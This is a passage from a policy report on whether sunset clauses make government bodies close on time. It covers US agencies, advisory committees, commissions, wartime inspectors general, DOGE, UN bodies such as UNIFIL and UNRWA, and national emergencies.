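The New Deal is a useful test because the same president and party created all the agencies in the same crisis, which removes many other differences between them. Boin and colleagues followed 63 New Deal agencies until the end of 2007, by which time 47 had ended. They counted eleven as starting with a sunset clause, meaning that the *Government Manual* mentioned an official cutoff date or a fixed budget. A fixed budget isn't quite a sunset clause in the ordinary sense, since an agency can get more money without anyone renewing its mandate.

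| Group of agencies | Ended | Share | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman: existing in 1923, compared with 1973 | about 27 of 180 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis: all created 1946–1997 | 251 of 426 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Lewis: temporary agencies in the model | 18 of 20 | 90% | 10.5% |
| Lewis: other agencies in the model | 233 of 403 | 58% | 3.7% |
| Boin and colleagues: New Deal bodies, to 2007 | 47 of 63 | 75% | 2.5% |

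The eleven bodies with a clause lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 years for the rest. These averages treat the sixteen surviving bodies as if they had ended in 2007, so the true averages will be longer.

The eleven bodies created with an end date lasted 21.6 years on average, which is surprisingly long for organizations that were supposed to be temporary. The study doesn't identify them, but its list of dates implies that at least one lasted 55 years or more. Together the eleven must have lasted about 238 years. No New Deal body on the list ended between the ages of 32 and 54, and the eleven longest-lived of those that ended earlier lasted only 209 years in total.

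The coefficient for a sunset clause is 0.581, which means about 1.8 times the hazard of termination. The standard error is 0.413, which gives a 95 percent interval for the hazard ratio of about 0.8 to 4.0. The data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in risk to a quadrupling.

The lack of a significant effect, which Boin and colleagues call "particularly intriguing," is less surprising given the small sample. With a standard error of 0.413, the estimated hazard for agencies with a sunset clause would have to be about 2.2 times that of agencies without one to be significant. Even if clauses really doubled the yearly risk of termination, a study like this would fail to find a significant effect more often than not.

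The interval also barely includes Lewis's ratio of 3.7. If clauses had raised the risk that much during the New Deal, the study of that period would have had almost a 90% chance of finding a significant effect, so its result is mild evidence that they raised it less. But chance could easily produce the difference between the two estimates. A rough average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, gives a ratio of about 2.8, with an interval from 1.7 to 4.6. The two studies define a planned end differently, so this average isn't very reliable, but it seems a better guess than either no effect or four times the risk.

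William O. Douglas told Roosevelt that each of his agencies should end within ten years, and more of them did than Douglas's memoir suggests. Of the 63 bodies, 30 closed within about ten years of their creation, and most of those, at least 20, had no sunset clause. Sixteen of the 63 still exist, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Douglas chaired.

### The date or the task?

Neither study can show that an end date causes an agency to close. Founders choose which agencies get one, and presumably choose those whose work they expect to end. Lewis describes temporary agencies as those with "a discrete, time-bound function" and gives the example of the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings banks. An agency like that might have closed at about the same time without a deadline, because it would have run out of assets to sell.

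Eight of the 63 bodies were New Deal organizations created to relieve the poverty and unemployment of the Depression. They lasted 8.1 years on average, far less time than the eleven with a sunset clause. Boin and colleagues attribute their short lives to the end of mass unemployment and conclude that sunset clauses had little if anything to do with it. The war that ended the Depression also gave the government other uses for the money.

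This may be why Lewis found the larger effect. His temporary agencies had jobs that could be finished, while a New Deal body could count as having a sunset clause just because it had a fixed budget. When Boin and colleagues controlled for relief work and the type of policy an agency handled, their estimate for agencies with a clause fell only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7 times the hazard of those without one. This weakly suggests that the date has some effect of its own, but eleven cases are too few to establish it.

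A better test would compare agencies that do similar work, some created with an end date and some without. Later research has mostly focused on politics and performance instead.

### Politics, statutes and wars

A hostile government seems to be about as dangerous to an agency as being temporary. In Lewis, an agency's hazard of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office at its creation. The hazard was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since a bill to close an agency is then easier to pass. When full control of the government passed from one party to the other, the hazard more than tripled. A sunset date just after such an election may be much more dangerous than one just before it.

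The New Deal bodies don't fit this pattern. Of those that had ended by 2007, 83 percent ended under a president and Congress of the party that had created them, the Democrats. Ronald Reagan, who campaigned against big government, ended none. Most of the closures came during or soon after the Depression and the Second World War, when the government's priorities changed without a change of party. In the later period Lewis studied, war also raised an agency's risk of termination to about two and a half times its peacetime level, as presidents reorganized agencies for the fighting.

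Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated at any given time as those created by executive action. A president can usually undo an executive order alone, while ending a statutory agency generally takes another statute. A sunset clause removes this protection. However, Boin and colleagues found that creation by law had no significant effect among the New Deal bodies once they controlled for other characteristics.

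### When agencies are most at risk

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that a bureau is most vulnerable at birth and becomes less likely to die as it ages and gathers allies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that the risk should instead start low, rise to a peak and then fall. Politicians learn how good an agency is mainly from rare and visible failures, such as a scandal or a disaster. Because closing an agency is hard to do and hard to reverse, they do better to wait for more evidence. Bad agencies therefore tend to survive for a few years until enough failures come to light, and agencies that get through this period without many failures become safer.

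Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended, using a revised version of the earlier data that excluded temporary agencies. Their models favoured a risk that rises and then falls, but the timing of the peak is less certain. The abstract gives five years after creation, while the conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. When they estimated the risk separately for each year of age, it was highest in years two and five, and they couldn't distinguish the two statistically. The evidence for a rise after the first year was also fairly weak in that test.

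If the theory is right, the best end date would be between five and twelve years after an agency's creation, and many states chose cycles close to that. A date in the first year or two would arrive before legislators had learned much about the agency, while one after twenty years would leave most of the bad agencies to be dealt with in the ordinary way, if at all.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money, including severance pay and the expense of moving its programmes elsewhere, even though politicians often justify abolition as a way to save money. The link with deficits weakened when they controlled for the number of new agencies created each year.

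### Missed targets didn't raise the risk in Britain

British research also suggests that politics matters, but its findings differ from the American ones. Greasley and Hanretty, in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, studied 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Contrary to their expectations and to the American pattern, they found no added risk to bodies when the party that created them lost power to the other side. Right-wing governments and heavily indebted governments ended more bodies, and the debt finding is the opposite of the American result on deficits. Regulators were safer than bodies that existed to represent consumers or other groups, perhaps because abolishing a regulator makes investors doubt the government's promises. Greasley and Hanretty count mergers and other reorganizations as terminations, so their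 figures include many bodies whose work continued.

James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2016), in *The politics of agency death*, studied a different group, the executive agencies that delivered services under British government departments between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tried to make their mark by ending agencies that previous ministers had created, especially agencies that received a lot of media attention. Both studies may be right, because a new minister often comes from the same party as the last one.

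Advisory bodies were easier targets than either group. After the coalition government announced large cuts to public bodies in 2010, O'Leary (2015) found that advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be marked for abolition or merger. These bodies rarely have a separate budget and often have few staff, so closing them probably reduced the number of public bodies more than it reduced spending. Texas and Mississippi also closed mostly minor or inactive boards.

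James and colleagues found that agencies that did badly against their official targets were no more likely to be terminated than those that did well. The agencies that replaced terminated ones performed no better. These findings are the most troubling for supporters of sunset review, because the evidence a review gathers won't help much if legislators decide on other grounds.

A more charitable reading is that official targets can be poor measures of an agency's value, and that a minister may sensibly replace a failing agency's chief executive instead of closing the agency. These British agencies also faced no general schedule of sunset reviews that might have forced ministers to look at the evidence. Still, ministers already had the performance figures and the power to act on them, and the figures made no detectable difference to which agencies survived.

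## Do temporary commissions, offices and international missions close on time?

Advisory bodies were the easiest to close in Britain, and in the United States they form the largest group of public bodies with a built-in end date. Few of the American ones close on time, because the agencies they advise routinely renew them. Commissions set up to write a single report, however, often close within months of their original date. Most of the United Nations' best-known temporary bodies have lasted for decades. The Security Council founded its "interim" force in Lebanon for six months in 1978, but has told it to stop operating on December 31, 2026.

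### A two-year limit that agencies can extend themselves

Federal advisory committees bring in outsiders to advise officials on subjects from medicine to fisheries. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023. About 68,000 people served on them in fiscal year 2014, at a cost of more than $334 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2015).

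Like a state sunset law, the 1972 law that governs these committees ends them by default, and McMurtry notes that each renewal lasts only two more years. But while a Texas agency needs a bill that passes both chambers to be renewed, a federal agency that wants to keep a committee it created needs only to file a new charter and justify the renewal to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the system. The agency has to explain why the committee is essential, why it serves the public interest, and why nobody else could do the work. The official who gives this explanation often works for the agency that receives the committee's advice.

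In the late 1990s the GSA didn't check these explanations closely. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* that more than a third of the charters and justification letters it examined lacked at least one required item. The law also required the GSA to review committees every year, but it made no independent judgment about whether they should continue, merge or end. Practice may have improved since then, but the agency that wants a committee still writes the case for keeping it.

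The limit matters even less for committees required by statute, which make up 58 percent of the total. Congress can exempt such a committee from the two-year rule, and an agency can't easily close one that the law requires. Presidential directives account for another 3 percent. These presidential committees have a two-year limit, but their charters typically describe the need for them as continuing (Congressional Research Service, 2022).

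A rough estimate for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has more committees than any other department, suggests that the limit rarely ends one. HHS had 264 committees in fiscal year 2023. If they all ran on a two-year cycle, about 132 would have come up for renewal each year. HHS terminated two in fiscal year 2024, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. Even if both ended because nobody renewed them, about 98 percent of the committees due for renewal would have continued.

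Committees at other agencies have closed, and new ones appear every year. Congress created ten by statute in fiscal year 2014. But the total stayed around 1,000 for years, so about as many committees must have closed as were created over that period.

### The cuts of 2019 and 2025

Presidents who want fewer committees have usually ordered cuts instead of relying on the end dates. In 1993 Bill Clinton told agencies to close a third of their committees that no statute or presidential directive required by the end of that fiscal year. In June 2019 Donald Trump ordered each agency to end at least a third of the committees it had created on its own authority, and capped such committees at 350 across the government, with some exceptions.

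Joe Biden revoked the 2019 order on his first day in office. There were 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023, close to the usual number, so any reduction in 2019 was either small or temporary. The one-third target applied only to committees that agencies had chosen to create, so it didn't cover most of them.

The cuts of 2025 went much further. In February, Trump closed some named committees by order and told certain agency heads to identify more (McKenzie and Taylor 2025, *FYI science policy briefs*). By early November, the administration had cut about 160 committees, almost a third of them against the advice of their overseeing agencies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025). Preliminary GSA data show that about 15 percent of all committees had been formally terminated by the end of September.

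HHS ended two committees in fiscal year 2024 and 77 in 2025, according to a *Nature* analysis that Scientific American republished. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0* counts 75 out of 273. Either figure is more than a quarter of the department's committees. NASA lost more than half of its committees.

In 2025 the White House ended these committees before their end dates, evidently because it didn't want to wait. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes a woman with long COVID who had served for only a few months on a committee about the disease when she received an email ending it "effective immediately." The administration could instead have declined to renew any discretionary committee, and the two-year limit would have ended nearly all of them within two years. The Justice Department's commission on forensic science ended in roughly this way in April 2017,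 when the department let its charter run out.

The end date is weak and the closures are abrupt because an agency can renew a committee with a letter, and a new administration can usually end it just as easily. Statutory committees are safer from abrupt closure, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out in its coverage of the cuts.

But an agency can stop a committee's work without abolishing it. The Department of Homeland Security fired the members of many of its committees on Inauguration Day. It later formally terminated three panels and left about a dozen without members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip Defying Agency Advice*. Committees without members still count as open, so the 15 percent figure probably understates how many stopped working in 2025.

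### Commissions that write one report

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 and gave it 18 months to report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission had trouble getting documents and witnesses from the executive branch and asked for more time. Congress gave it another 60 days. It published its report on July 22, 2004, four days before the new deadline, and closed on August 21.

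After the 9/11 Commission closed, its members raised private money and kept pressing for its recommendations through a non-profit group, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, until the end of 2005. The group had no subpoena power, public budget or official mandate, so its work hardly counts as evading the commission's deadline.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had until December 15, 2010, to report on the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. It published its report six weeks late and closed in February 2011. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence got an extra year from Congress, delivered its final report in March 2021, and closed that October. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, then funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired some of the commission's staff.

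All three commissions missed their first deadline, by between six weeks and a year, which is short compared with the delays described below. It also helps that a commission like this has clearly finished once it delivers its report. A standing advisory committee has no such endpoint, because its agency will always have more questions for it.

### The inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan

Congress tied the closing of two wartime audit offices to events instead of dates, and the results were less tidy. In November 2003 it created an inspector general for the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration that governed occupied Iraq. The office was to close six months after the authority dissolved. The authority handed power to an Iraqi government on June 28, 2004, so the office had until late December.

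Most of the reconstruction money was still unspent at that point. In October 2004 Congress renamed the office the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR) and tied its closing date to how much of the main reconstruction fund had been committed. In 2006 a clause in a large defence bill set a fixed closing date of October 1, 2007. Members of both parties objected that the office was still uncovering waste and fraud, and Congress reversed the clause within about two months. SIGIR closed in October 2013, almost nine years after its first end date.

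These renewals look more like good judgment than neglect. Congress approved each one, and closing the audit office before the money ran out would have left billions of dollars with less scrutiny. The original closing date was a poor guess about how long reconstruction would take.

Congress learned from this when it created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in January 2008. The law required SIGAR to close 180 days after the unspent money for rebuilding Afghanistan fell below $250 million, rather than on a calendar date. This kept the auditors at work for as long as there was much to audit, but it also kept the office open after the Afghan government fell to the Taliban in August 2021, because American aid was still unspent. Congress later replaced the spending test with a fixed date, January 31, 2026, and SIGAR published its final major report in December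 2025 as it prepared to close.

Under the original test, SIGAR could not have closed late, however long it lasted. A condition like this avoids an arbitrary date, but it lets whoever controls the condition decide when the body closes. For SIGAR that was largely Congress, which could keep the office open by appropriating more money for Afghanistan.

### DOGE on July 4, 2026

President Trump's order establishing the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, on January 20, 2025, renamed an existing White House technology office, the U.S. Digital Service, as the U.S. DOGE Service. Inside it, the order created a temporary organization that "shall terminate on July 4, 2026." The U.S. DOGE Service itself had no end date. Elon Musk, who led the effort at first, wrote that DOGE's final step would be to delete itself.

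DOGE seems to have broken up well before then. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist," then clarified that its principles were "alive and well," according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down*. People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down* cites a Reuters report that the central organization had effectively disbanded and some of its officials had taken permanent posts in federal agencies. Williams (2026), in *DOGE's official July 4 expiration date leaves a lasting legacy*, also dates the shutdown to late 2025.

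DOGE formally ended on July 4, and its website went offline (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*). Its X account announced that its formal mission was over but that "the mission to eliminate waste, fraud, and abuse will continue" (Mansfield, *More than a year after Elon Musk's departure, DOGE formally shuts down*).

What remained was fairly substantial:

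- The U.S. DOGE Service stayed open, since the order gave it no end date. It had turned from cutting costs towards improving public services, much as the Digital Service had done before it, and the White House requested another $35 million for it.
- Several DOGE veterans, including Airbnb's co-founder Joe Gebbia, moved to the National Design Studio, a separate temporary office that redesigns government websites.
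- Other former officials kept their permanent jobs across the agencies.
- More than a dozen lawsuits over cancelled grants, layoffs and access to personal data were still pending.

Unlike the 9/11 Commission, DOGE left no final report for anyone to check against its mandate. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress that there would not be one because the results were visible in agency budgets. DOGE claimed about $215 billion in savings, compared with Musk's initial target of $2 trillion, but the Government Accountability Office and other organizations said they could not fully verify the claim.

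Under the terms of the order, this is the clearest success among the American cases, since the temporary organization ended on the day its founder chose. But it is weak evidence that the deadline caused the ending, because Musk had left in May 2025, the central team had apparently dispersed by November, and little was left to close on July 4. A stronger test would be a body that still had a leader, a staff and plans for the following year when its end date arrived.

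The outcome is also hard to classify. The cost-cutting team closed, and some of its people kept doing similar work in permanent posts, but no law or order moved its functions as a whole to another body. It seems fair to call this a closure with a partial transfer of staff, though someone who cared mainly about the continued influence of DOGE's former officials would reasonably call it closer to survival.

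### Two refugee agencies

The UN General Assembly created the Office of the High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) in December 1950 to help people displaced in Europe by the Second World War. The office opened in January 1951 with a three-year mandate. The Assembly renewed the mandate ten times, for five years each time. In December 2003 it removed the time limit and told the office to continue "until the refugee problem is solved."

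The Assembly may have been more candid here than in any other renewal on record, because it gave up the idea that the agency was temporary. The original task could in principle be finished, since a finite number of Europeans had lost their homes in the war. But new groups of refugees kept appearing, beginning with those from Hungary in 1956, and member states used the office they already had. By 2003 nobody could seriously claim that another five years would finish the work. Removing the end date also ended the regular decision on whether to keep the agency, but after fifty years of renewals that loss was probably small.

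The UN General Assembly founded the UN Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees (UNRWA) in December 1949. The founding resolution called for direct relief to end by December 31, 1950, unless the Assembly decided otherwise. The Assembly has repeatedly extended the agency's mandate since then, generally for about three years at a time. In December 2025 it extended the mandate again, to June 30, 2029.

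UNRWA runs schools and clinics that its users can't do without, and the General Assembly has tied its work to a political settlement that the agency can't bring about. Its critics, above all Israel, argue that the agency helps keep the refugee question open, while its defenders answer that it is open because there has been no settlement. We would expect renewal every three years under either account, so the number of renewals can't show which is right.

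### The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals

The Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and another for Rwanda in 1994. Neither had an end date at first. In 2003 the Council called on both to finish their trials by the end of 2008 and all remaining work, including appeals, in 2010. The Rwanda tribunal closed at the end of 2015 and the Yugoslavia tribunal at the end of 2017, five and seven years late.

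A court can't easily close while people it has charged are still free. Ratko Mladić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb army, avoided arrest until May 2011, after the tribunal's deadline for finishing all its work had passed. The tribunal convicted him in November 2017, about five weeks before it closed.

Mladić's appeal then went to the residual mechanism, a court the Security Council had created in 2010 to take over the two tribunals' remaining work. That work included appeals, fugitives, protected witnesses, archives and the supervision of prison sentences. The mechanism upheld his life sentence in 2021. Both tribunals therefore count as transfers of functions, though the trials, which were most of their work, did end.

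The Council wanted the mechanism to be a "small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time. Its first term ran for four years from July 2012. The mechanism then continues in two-year terms, each following a review, unless the Council decides otherwise. This reverses the usual default of a sunset clause, because the mechanism stays open if the Council can't agree. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to close it.

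The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which took over the remaining work of the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals, was still operating after its review in 2024. By then it had accounted for every fugitive indicted by the Rwanda tribunal, but some prisoners still had decades to serve under supervision. The UN Security Council could transfer that supervision to national courts or another UN office. Unless it does, the Mechanism could stay open for decades.

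### UNIFIL's six months

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) was founded with an almost perfect sunset clause. After Israel invaded southern Lebanon, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 426 (1978)* established the force for "an initial period of six months". It could continue after that only if it was required and the Council so decided. Any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing a renewal.

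For 47 years, the UN Security Council kept renewing UNIFIL, its peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, without deciding to close it. UNIFIL's first job was to confirm that Israeli forces had withdrawn and to help the Lebanese government restore its authority in the south. The Council gave it a larger mandate after the 2006 war between Israel and the Iran-backed armed group Hezbollah. By the end of 2026, when its mandate is due to end, the force will have operated for more than 48 years, or about 97 times its original six-month term.

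On August 28, 2025, the UN Security Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate of UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, "for a final time" (UN Security Council, *Security Council Extends UNIFIL's Mandate*, 2025). Lebanon had asked for one more year, and the Council gave it sixteen months, to December 31, 2026. The decision followed pressure from the United States and Israel, which argued that the force had failed to stop Hezbollah's military buildup (The Times of Israel, *Lebanese PM says proposal in works to keep UNIFIL operating*, 2026). UNIFIL officials reply that the Council never told them to disarm Hezbollah, and that the force helped keep the border calm for 17 years.

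Even a final date leaves a long ending. Libnanews' *UNIFIL* sets out three stages:

1. Operations under the old mandate stop on December 31, 2026.
2. The troops withdraw within a year. UN planners expect most of them, with their equipment, to be home by June 30, 2027.
3. Liquidation follows, when staff settle contracts, claims and accounts under a small guard. One planning scenario kept 1,037 military and 464 civilian staff for the last phase of withdrawal and closure.

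The 2025 resolution lets UNIFIL do slightly more than wind down during its withdrawal. It may rescue aid workers in danger and contribute to protecting civilians and delivering aid "within the limits of its capacities."

The Council had also asked the Secretary-General to present options by June 1, 2026, for what should follow the force. Six months after that date, diplomats were no closer to agreeing on a new mission, according to Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The National's *France proposes plan to keep peacekeepers in Lebanon* (2026). In November all 15 Council members reaffirmed their support for UNIFIL. When a reporter asked whether that support extended beyond December 31, the Council's president declined to comment, according to Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026).

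### An extension that avoids the word

In early December, France circulated a draft resolution that would continue part of UNIFIL's work. The troops would still leave in stages, and liquidation would begin by December 31, 2027. In the meantime, they would monitor compliance with the Council's 2006 ceasefire resolution and with a framework the United States brokered in June 2026. They would also help the Lebanese army clear mines and carry messages between the Lebanese and Israeli militaries. A UN diplomat told The National that the Americans had two conditions: "no extension for Unifil, no financial implications."

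If the Council adopts the draft, UNIFIL's mandate will end on time, but its peacekeepers will go on monitoring a ceasefire. That would count as a partial renewal, because the Council, which has authority over the mission, would have chosen to continue some of its functions past the date. Such a deliberate choice wouldn't be neglect, and because the vote would be open, it wouldn't really be evasion either. A count of expired mandates would record a full closure, which would be wrong for at least several months.

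There is a serious case for continuing the mission. Israel invaded Lebanon again in March 2026 and occupies a zone behind what it calls the yellow line. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon* (2026) quotes the UNIFIL commander as saying that nearly 11,000 people still live there, though the diplomat who spoke to The National put the number at 15,000. Residents of three villages depend on peacekeepers to escort their convoys in and out. One village's mayor compared life there to prison and feared what would happen when the escorts stopped. Human Rights Watch wants an international force to stay, with a mandate to protect civilians and monitor violations by both sides.

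Israel doesn't want any UN presence on its northern border. The Council had not agreed on the French draft as of December 4, and the diplomat said members needed to settle it before December 20. Lebanon's prime minister, Nawaf Salam, acknowledged that the plan would leave the question of a successor open and only buy "some extra time."

Even so, this deadline has already had more effect than the earlier ones. UNIFIL has confirmed that it will start to leave when the mandate ends (The Times of Israel, *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends*, 2026). The force has more than 7,000 troops to send home and no new money, and long before the last of them leaves, it will probably be unable to do much. Another reversal is possible, but it would need a new vote, which the United States could veto.

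UNIFIL is also unusual among peacekeeping missions for lasting so long. The UN has run more than 70 peacekeeping operations since 1948 and had only 11 in the field in 2025, so most have ended. The long-running ones are well known partly because they are still operating. The mission in Mali closed quickly. The Council ended its mandate on June 30, 2023, two weeks after Mali's government told it to leave, and a force of about 13,000 had withdrawn by the end of that year.

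### Dead and dormant international organizations

Two studies cover international organizations more systematically, but neither examines deadlines. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) follows 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2015, more than a third of which had ended. In related work, she found that outside shocks such as wars and economic crises were a leading cause, and that organizations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members, or lacked a central structure.

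That death rate is much higher than the reputation of international bodies would suggest. It is still lower than the 59 percent Lewis found for American federal agencies over half a century, even though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study covers a period four times as long. The comparison is rough, because many of her organizations were young when her study period ended and the two studies define an ending differently.

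Organizations can also stop making progress without formally closing. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) sorts international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 by whether they were making any progress on their goals. About 52 percent were working and about 10 percent were dead. The other 38 percent or so were what she calls zombies, which kept up some appearance of activity, such as occasional meetings, without advancing their mandates.

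Gray found that organizations did better when they could attract capable staff, which depended on how much freedom the staff had to make policy and on whether the headquarters was somewhere people wanted to live. An economic organization, for example, can do little without economists. The finding is a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since good people also avoid organizations that are already failing.

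Sunset clauses would suit the organizations Gray calls zombies. They can survive without anyone defending them, because closing one usually takes an agreement among governments that have other priorities. With an end date, each would close unless its members cared enough to renew it. The European Coal and Steel Community's founding treaty had a fifty-year term and expired on schedule on July 23, 2002, when the organization's assets and remaining tasks passed to the European Community. That successor already existed and had the same members, which must have made the expiry much easier to accept.

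### First dates and actual endings

The table compares each body's first end date with what had happened to it by early December 2026. Most of the bodies are well known, and those that survive for decades become better known than those that close quietly, so the table can't give an overall closure rate.

| Body | First end date or target | Actual end or latest date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Report due May 2004 | August 2004 | Closed after a 60-day extension |
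| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Report due December 2010 | February 2011 | Closed; report six weeks late |
| Inspector general for Iraq (SIGIR) | December 2004 | October 2013 | Renewed more than once, then closed |
| Inspector general for Afghanistan (SIGAR) | 180 days after unspent funds fell below $250 million | January 31, 2026 | Congress replaced the condition with a fixed closing date |
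| DOGE temporary organization | July 4, 2026 | July 4, 2026; reportedly disbanded by November 2025 | Closed; permanent service and some staff remained |
| UNHCR | End of 1953 | No end date | Renewed ten times, then made permanent |
| UNRWA | Direct relief to end by December 1950 | Mandate runs to June 2029 | Renewed repeatedly |
| Rwanda tribunal | 2010 (target set in 2003) | December 2015 | Closed; remaining functions transferred |
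| Yugoslavia tribunal | 2010 (target set in 2003) | December 2017 | Closed; remaining functions transferred |
| Residual mechanism for the tribunals | Mid-2016 | Still open after its 2024 review | Continues unless the Security Council decides otherwise |
| European Coal and Steel Community | July 2002 | July 2002 | Closed on time; functions transferred |
| UNIFIL | September 1978 | Operations due to stop December 31, 2026 | Renewed for decades; withdrawal due in 2027, with some tasks still under negotiation |

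## Do emergency powers and programmes end with the emergency?

American emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, while costly emergency benefits have more often stopped within a few years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, extra federal unemployment benefits ended in September 2021, but the national emergency stayed in force until April 2023. Both patterns have large exceptions, and who has to approve a renewal may matter just as much. The UN Security Council had to vote each time it extended its force in Lebanon, whereas a US president can extend a national emergency alone by publishing a short notice.

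### One year at a time

In the early 1970s, the US Senate created a committee to study the effects of ending the only national emergency known to be in force, which Harry Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism." The committee found three more in force, including one over a 1970 postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). It also identified about 470 emergency powers that Congress had given presidents and never taken back, according to *National Emergencies*, a briefing from The Conference Board, a business research group.

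Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president who declares an emergency can use special powers in other laws. The most used of these laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president freeze foreign assets and block trade. Each declaration ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before it.

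The Act also says that every six months each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency. A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, who had helped to create the Act, considered the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record from the next 25 years or so of Congress discussing the end of any emergency. Both chambers now seem to read the clause as allowing a vote every six months, and nothing in the Act forces them to hold one.

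### Why Congress needs two-thirds

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and doesn't go to the president. The Supreme Court's 1983 *Chadha* decision made that method unconstitutional, so Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president with 34 loyal senators can therefore keep any emergency in force. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress couldn't override him. Joe Biden ended that emergency on his first day in office, and Trump declared a new one on the day he returned.

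Congress has never ended an emergency against a president's will. By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency about a month before his administration had planned to.

Some legislators want emergencies to end by default. The ARTICLE ONE Act would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. A House committee approved the bill unanimously and sent it to the full House in December 2024, but the House never voted on it, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025). An earlier Senate bill would have changed much less than it seemed to, because it exempted emergencies declared under IEEPA, which were all but three of the 34 then in force (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

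### Forty-seven emergencies in force

At least 47 national emergencies were in force on June 24, 2026. This count is based on *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, in which the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, lists all 91 declarations made up to that date.

| Status on June 24, 2026 | Declarations | Share of 91 |
|---|---|---|
| In force, renewed at least once | 44 | 48% |
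| In force, still in the first year | 3 | 3% |
| Ended | 34 | 37% |
| Apparently never renewed or formally ended | 4 | 4% |
| Unclear | 6 | 7% |

Other counts differ a little, probably because some orders only expand an older emergency and people disagree about whether to count them. The Conference Board counted 52 in June 2025, and The Preamble counted 48 that August. All of these figures are well above the 34 in 2019.

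Half of the 47 emergencies are more than eleven years old, and twelve are more than twenty. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest on November 14, 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. In November 2025 Trump renewed the emergency for another year because, according to his notice in the Federal Register (2025), the United States was still carrying out the agreements that had freed the hostages.

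These emergencies end at about the same rate as ordinary government agencies. Of the 81 whose status is clear, 34 have ended. The 81 have been in force for about 860 years in total, so the rate is about 4 percent a year. Lewis found a rate of 3.8 percent for federal agencies, few of which had an end date. At 4 percent a year, a new emergency has about a two-in-three chance of lasting a decade, although the law ends it after one year by default.

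Presidents almost never let an emergency lapse. The 34 endings include 32 presidential orders, one act of Congress and one expiry. The expired emergency protected Russian assets connected with a uranium deal, and Barack Obama had already declared a new emergency protecting the same assets. Four others seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, including the one Obama declared over swine flu in 2009. Emergencies have reached an anniversary about 800 times, and presidents have let them lapse less than 1 percent of the time.

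The anniversaries do seem to prompt decisions, however. Ten of the emergencies that presidents ended by order finished on an anniversary or within the four days before one, whereas fewer than one would be expected to by chance. For example, Biden ended the emergency over Zimbabwe two days before its 21st anniversary. In at least three of the ten cases, another emergency took over the same subject, so the yearly date probably prompts some replacements as well as some real endings.

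One emergency lapsed by accident. In January 2017, a week before he left office, Obama renewed a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, two months early. The renewal lasted only a year, and Trump didn't sign the next one until March 2018. The Brennan Center describes this as a technical lapse of two months, but sanctions on Iran apparently continued without interruption.

### Are the renewals a formality?

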